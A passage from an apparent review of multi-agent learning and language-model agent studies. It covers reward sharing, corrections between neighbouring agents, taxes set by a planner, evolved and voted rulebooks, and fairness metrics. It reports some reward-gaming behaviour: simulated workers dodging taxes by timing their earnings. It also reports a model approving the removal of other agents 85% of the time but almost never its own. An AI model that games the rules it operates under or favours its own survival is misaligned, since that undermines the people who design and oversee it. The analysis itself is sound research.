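The fixed teams had already done well in an earlier experiment. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided six Cleanup agents into teams whose members learned from their team's average reward. In eight trials of each arrangement, two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one team of six.

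The single team usually had four cleaners and two pickers, more cleaners than it needed. The smaller teams usually settled on two cleaners and four pickers. One likely reason is that a member of the large team gets only a sixth of each apple it picks, so it gains little by leaving the river.

Radke and colleagues report high equality for the smaller teams, but they count the shared reward as income. They note that a single team scores 1 by definition, even though most of its members pick few apples. The table shows the equality scores their typical divisions of labour would give if all pickers collected the same amount and cleaners collected nothing.

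| Teams | Pickers | Cleaners | Equality of apples picked | Equality after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team of six | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Two teams of three, one cleaner each | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Three teams of two | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With three teams of two, both members of one team pick apples, while the other two teams each supply a cleaner. Every agent gives equal weight to its teammate's reward, but the team without a cleaner depends on the other two teams' cleaning.

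In another test, 30 agents with random partners played a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent gave up 1 point to help its partner. Agents could see which team a partner belonged to, so helping only teammates would have earned their own team the most in any single round. They helped only teammates when help was worth 2 points, but learned to help outsiders too when it was worth 5 or 10.

### Corrections from neighbours and taxes from a planner

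In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) let agents correct one another's rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference to its learning signal, and the neighbour subtracts the difference from its own.

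In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that keeps exploiting its partner reports 0, and the partner replies with −3. The exploiter then learns from −3 and its victim from 0, so the exploiter is no longer rewarded for defecting. Because this correction scales with the rewards, cooperation lasted when the researchers rescaled rewards during training, while methods in which agents send each other fixed amounts of reward often failed.

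The method relies on honest replies. If nobody replies, agents go back to learning selfishly, and a false reply can penalise an agent that hasn't exploited anyone. In Harvest, the main measure was how long the apples lasted, not how evenly agents shared them.

A central planner can also adjust the sharing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* describes the AI Economist, in which a planner learns a tax schedule while simulated workers learn how to earn under it. The planner can aim to maximize productivity multiplied by equality. Of the harvests discussed earlier, (3, 3, 3, 3) scores 12 and (12, 3, 3, 3) scores about 14, so a less equal harvest can score higher if the total rises enough. Skilled workers learned to reduce their taxes by changing when they earned. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning (2025)*, a similar planner changes taxes every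 100 steps without seeing how skilled each worker is.

| Method | Information needed | Training | Can an agent refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved reward networks | Every player's exact rewards or predictions | One run of a large population | No |
| Traded shares | Both agents' rewards and current shares | One run | Yes, but it cannot leave alone after a trade |
| Learned sharing levels | Team membership and every agent's reward and sharing level | One run, with changes every 96 episodes | Yes, by keeping more of its reward |
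| Fixed teams | Teammates' rewards | A new run for each team structure | No |
| Corrections from neighbours | Neighbours' reports and replies | One run | Yes, by staying silent |
| Learned taxes | Workers' incomes | One run in which planner and workers both learn | No, but it can change when it earns |

Adjusting an arrangement during learning is faster than retraining agents for each arrangement, but it gives a less clean test. Tilbury and Radke's second experiment combines the two approaches, using only one extra run to test the sharing levels found in their first experiment.

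### Evolved constitutions

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved constitutions, which are written rules listed in order of priority, for six language-model agents. The agents read the constitution before acting and do not learn from reward, so it governs their behaviour directly.

The agents form two teams of three on a small grid. One team needs 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other needs 120 of stone and 30 gems for a market. Every ten turns, a mechanism called the Overseer eliminates the agent that has delivered the least, so at most two agents survive all 40 turns. The fitness score is

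0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with negative scores counted as 0. Productivity measures how much of the two projects is complete, survival is the fraction of agents still alive, and conflict measures how often agents attack or steal.

A language model rewrites the rulebooks, which are kept in three separate populations of ten. Each rulebook is scored on two games, and every five iterations the best 20% of each population spread to the other two. The table shows averages over ten games for the best rulebook after 30 iterations and for three alternatives.

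| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, hoard and protect yourself | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written in one attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The highest possible score is 0.6. The top evolved rule is to deliver needed resources immediately. Others are to give surplus to teammates, announce only large finds, and attack only if attacked. Communication made up 0.9% of agents' actions under the evolved rules, compared with 62.2% under the helpful, harmless and honest rules. Claude had a harder task than the search because its published prompt explains the game but not the scoring formula, and Claude received no feedback.

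The survival term adds the same 0.1 to all three non-adversarial scores, because the Overseer eliminates four agents however well the group does. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless describe the term as protection for the worst-off. Their productivity term counts finished projects without tracking who supplied the materials, so one agent could do all the work while the rest benefit. They criticise total output as a measure for this same weakness. They do not report how evenly agents shared the work or what each agent gained.

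### Evolved rules and voted rules

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared evolved constitutions with rules that agents wrote themselves. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes, and all agents then voted without debate. The same kind of search produced the evolved constitutions, scoring each one on a single game.

In the public goods game, each of six players receives 10 tokens per round and chooses how many to put in a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends the round with 22.5 tokens, and the others end with 12.5 each. A player can also pay 1 token to remove 3 from someone else. The study also includes a longer version of the grid game and a trading game, with ten runs for each type of rules.

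| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Public goods, pool × 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool × 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved public goods rules told players to contribute all 10 tokens, spend a token to punish anyone who had contributed less, and announce that they would contribute. Niranjani and colleagues kept these rules when they lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so contributing destroyed tokens. The score hardly moved because it measures players' wealth relative to what full contribution would earn. But each player's income under full contribution fell from 15 tokens per round to 7.5, less than the 10 they would have kept if nobody had contributed. Agents that voted on their rules could see the new multiplier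 and adapt.

None of the 30 voting groups told players to pay to punish one another, but 15 adopted rules for redistributing resources. One public goods group's rules called for giving 5% of communal wealth to the poorest quarter of players whenever inequality was high. The simulation did not enforce such rules, and players in the public goods game could not give tokens to one another. Seven of the ten groups in that game therefore voted for redistribution they had no way to carry out.

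The study reports no equality score. In the public goods game, the evolved groups came close to full contribution, which would give every surviving player the same income. Their equality was a by-product of the game's equal division of the pool. In the grid game, the fitness score depended little on individuals. No agent survived all 80 turns in any run, yet the best evolved run scored 0.5, the highest score possible without survivors, because the teams had finished both projects.

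### Laws that bind the agents

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five language-model agents share a lake, and each needs seven fish per round. During play, the agents write laws as computer programs, which take effect after a majority vote. The laws can limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. No evolutionary search is used to produce them.

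When the lake could feed everyone, 75% of groups with laws lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without laws. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rehm also reports that the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality among the agents, was 4.5 with laws and 7.9 without on a 100-point scale. That difference was not statistically significant either.

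In the harshest setting, the lake eventually supports only 28 fish per round, enough for four of the five agents. Laws alone prevented starvation in one of 40 runs. Letting the agents reason for longer raised this to 11, as did giving the group a treasury of 100 units. All 11 groups that survived with longer reasoning did so by removing members, while ten of the 11 with a treasury kept all five agents alive. The Gini coefficient was 17.4 with longer reasoning and 9.3 with the treasury.

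Agents also judged the same kind of law differently when it affected them. One model approved its own proposals 85% of the time when they removed another agent, but 3% when they removed the agent that proposed them.

### Rulebooks for rival factions

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, gave two factions of three agents separate constitutions and evolved them against each other. The Blue faction began with cooperative rules and the Red faction with rules for free-riding. In each of 30 generations, a language model revised one faction's rules and then the other's, and two games determined the scores.

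Each faction's score uses the same three weights as before, but conflict now means free-riding within the faction. When each faction tried to raise its own score, Blue's rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782. Runs with multipliers of 1.2, 2 and 3 ended in similar near-ties. In another run, the researchers gave Red more hostile starting rules and the search rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score. Blue finished at 0.202 and Red at 0.794. The game was the same, so whether the factions ended up equal depended on the fitness function and Red's starting rules.

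In a grid game without a shared pool, rewarding each faction for its own score did not create a contest, as Red built its own projects. Kumar and colleagues therefore rewarded each faction for its lead over the other. Red finished 0.267 ahead when both factions could see everyone's actions, and 0.415 ahead when Blue could see only its own members. Red's better information may have helped it dominate, but these are single runs in which the lead changed hands.

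A near-tie between factions does not show that their members did equally well. The score penalises free-riding within a faction, but Kumar and colleagues report no individual incomes. The scores also need some caution because the published formula cannot give more than 0.8 in the public goods game, yet Red's reported score reached 0.823 in one generation.

### Fairness written into the search

Other searches include fairness in the fitness function. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules (2026)* evolves rules for choosing public projects from residents' votes and scores each rule on its usefulness to voters and its fairness.

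In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, language models wrote the agents' policies for Cleanup as programs. When the goal was the highest total reward, the programs permanently assigned cleaning to particular agents, which hurt the worst-off agents. When the goal was the highest reward for the worst-off agent, every run produced an explicit way of sharing the work. Three of the four runs rotated cleaning duty about every 50 steps, and the fourth had all agents clean and collect at the same times. With one of the two language models tested, rotation reduced efficiency by no more than 1%.
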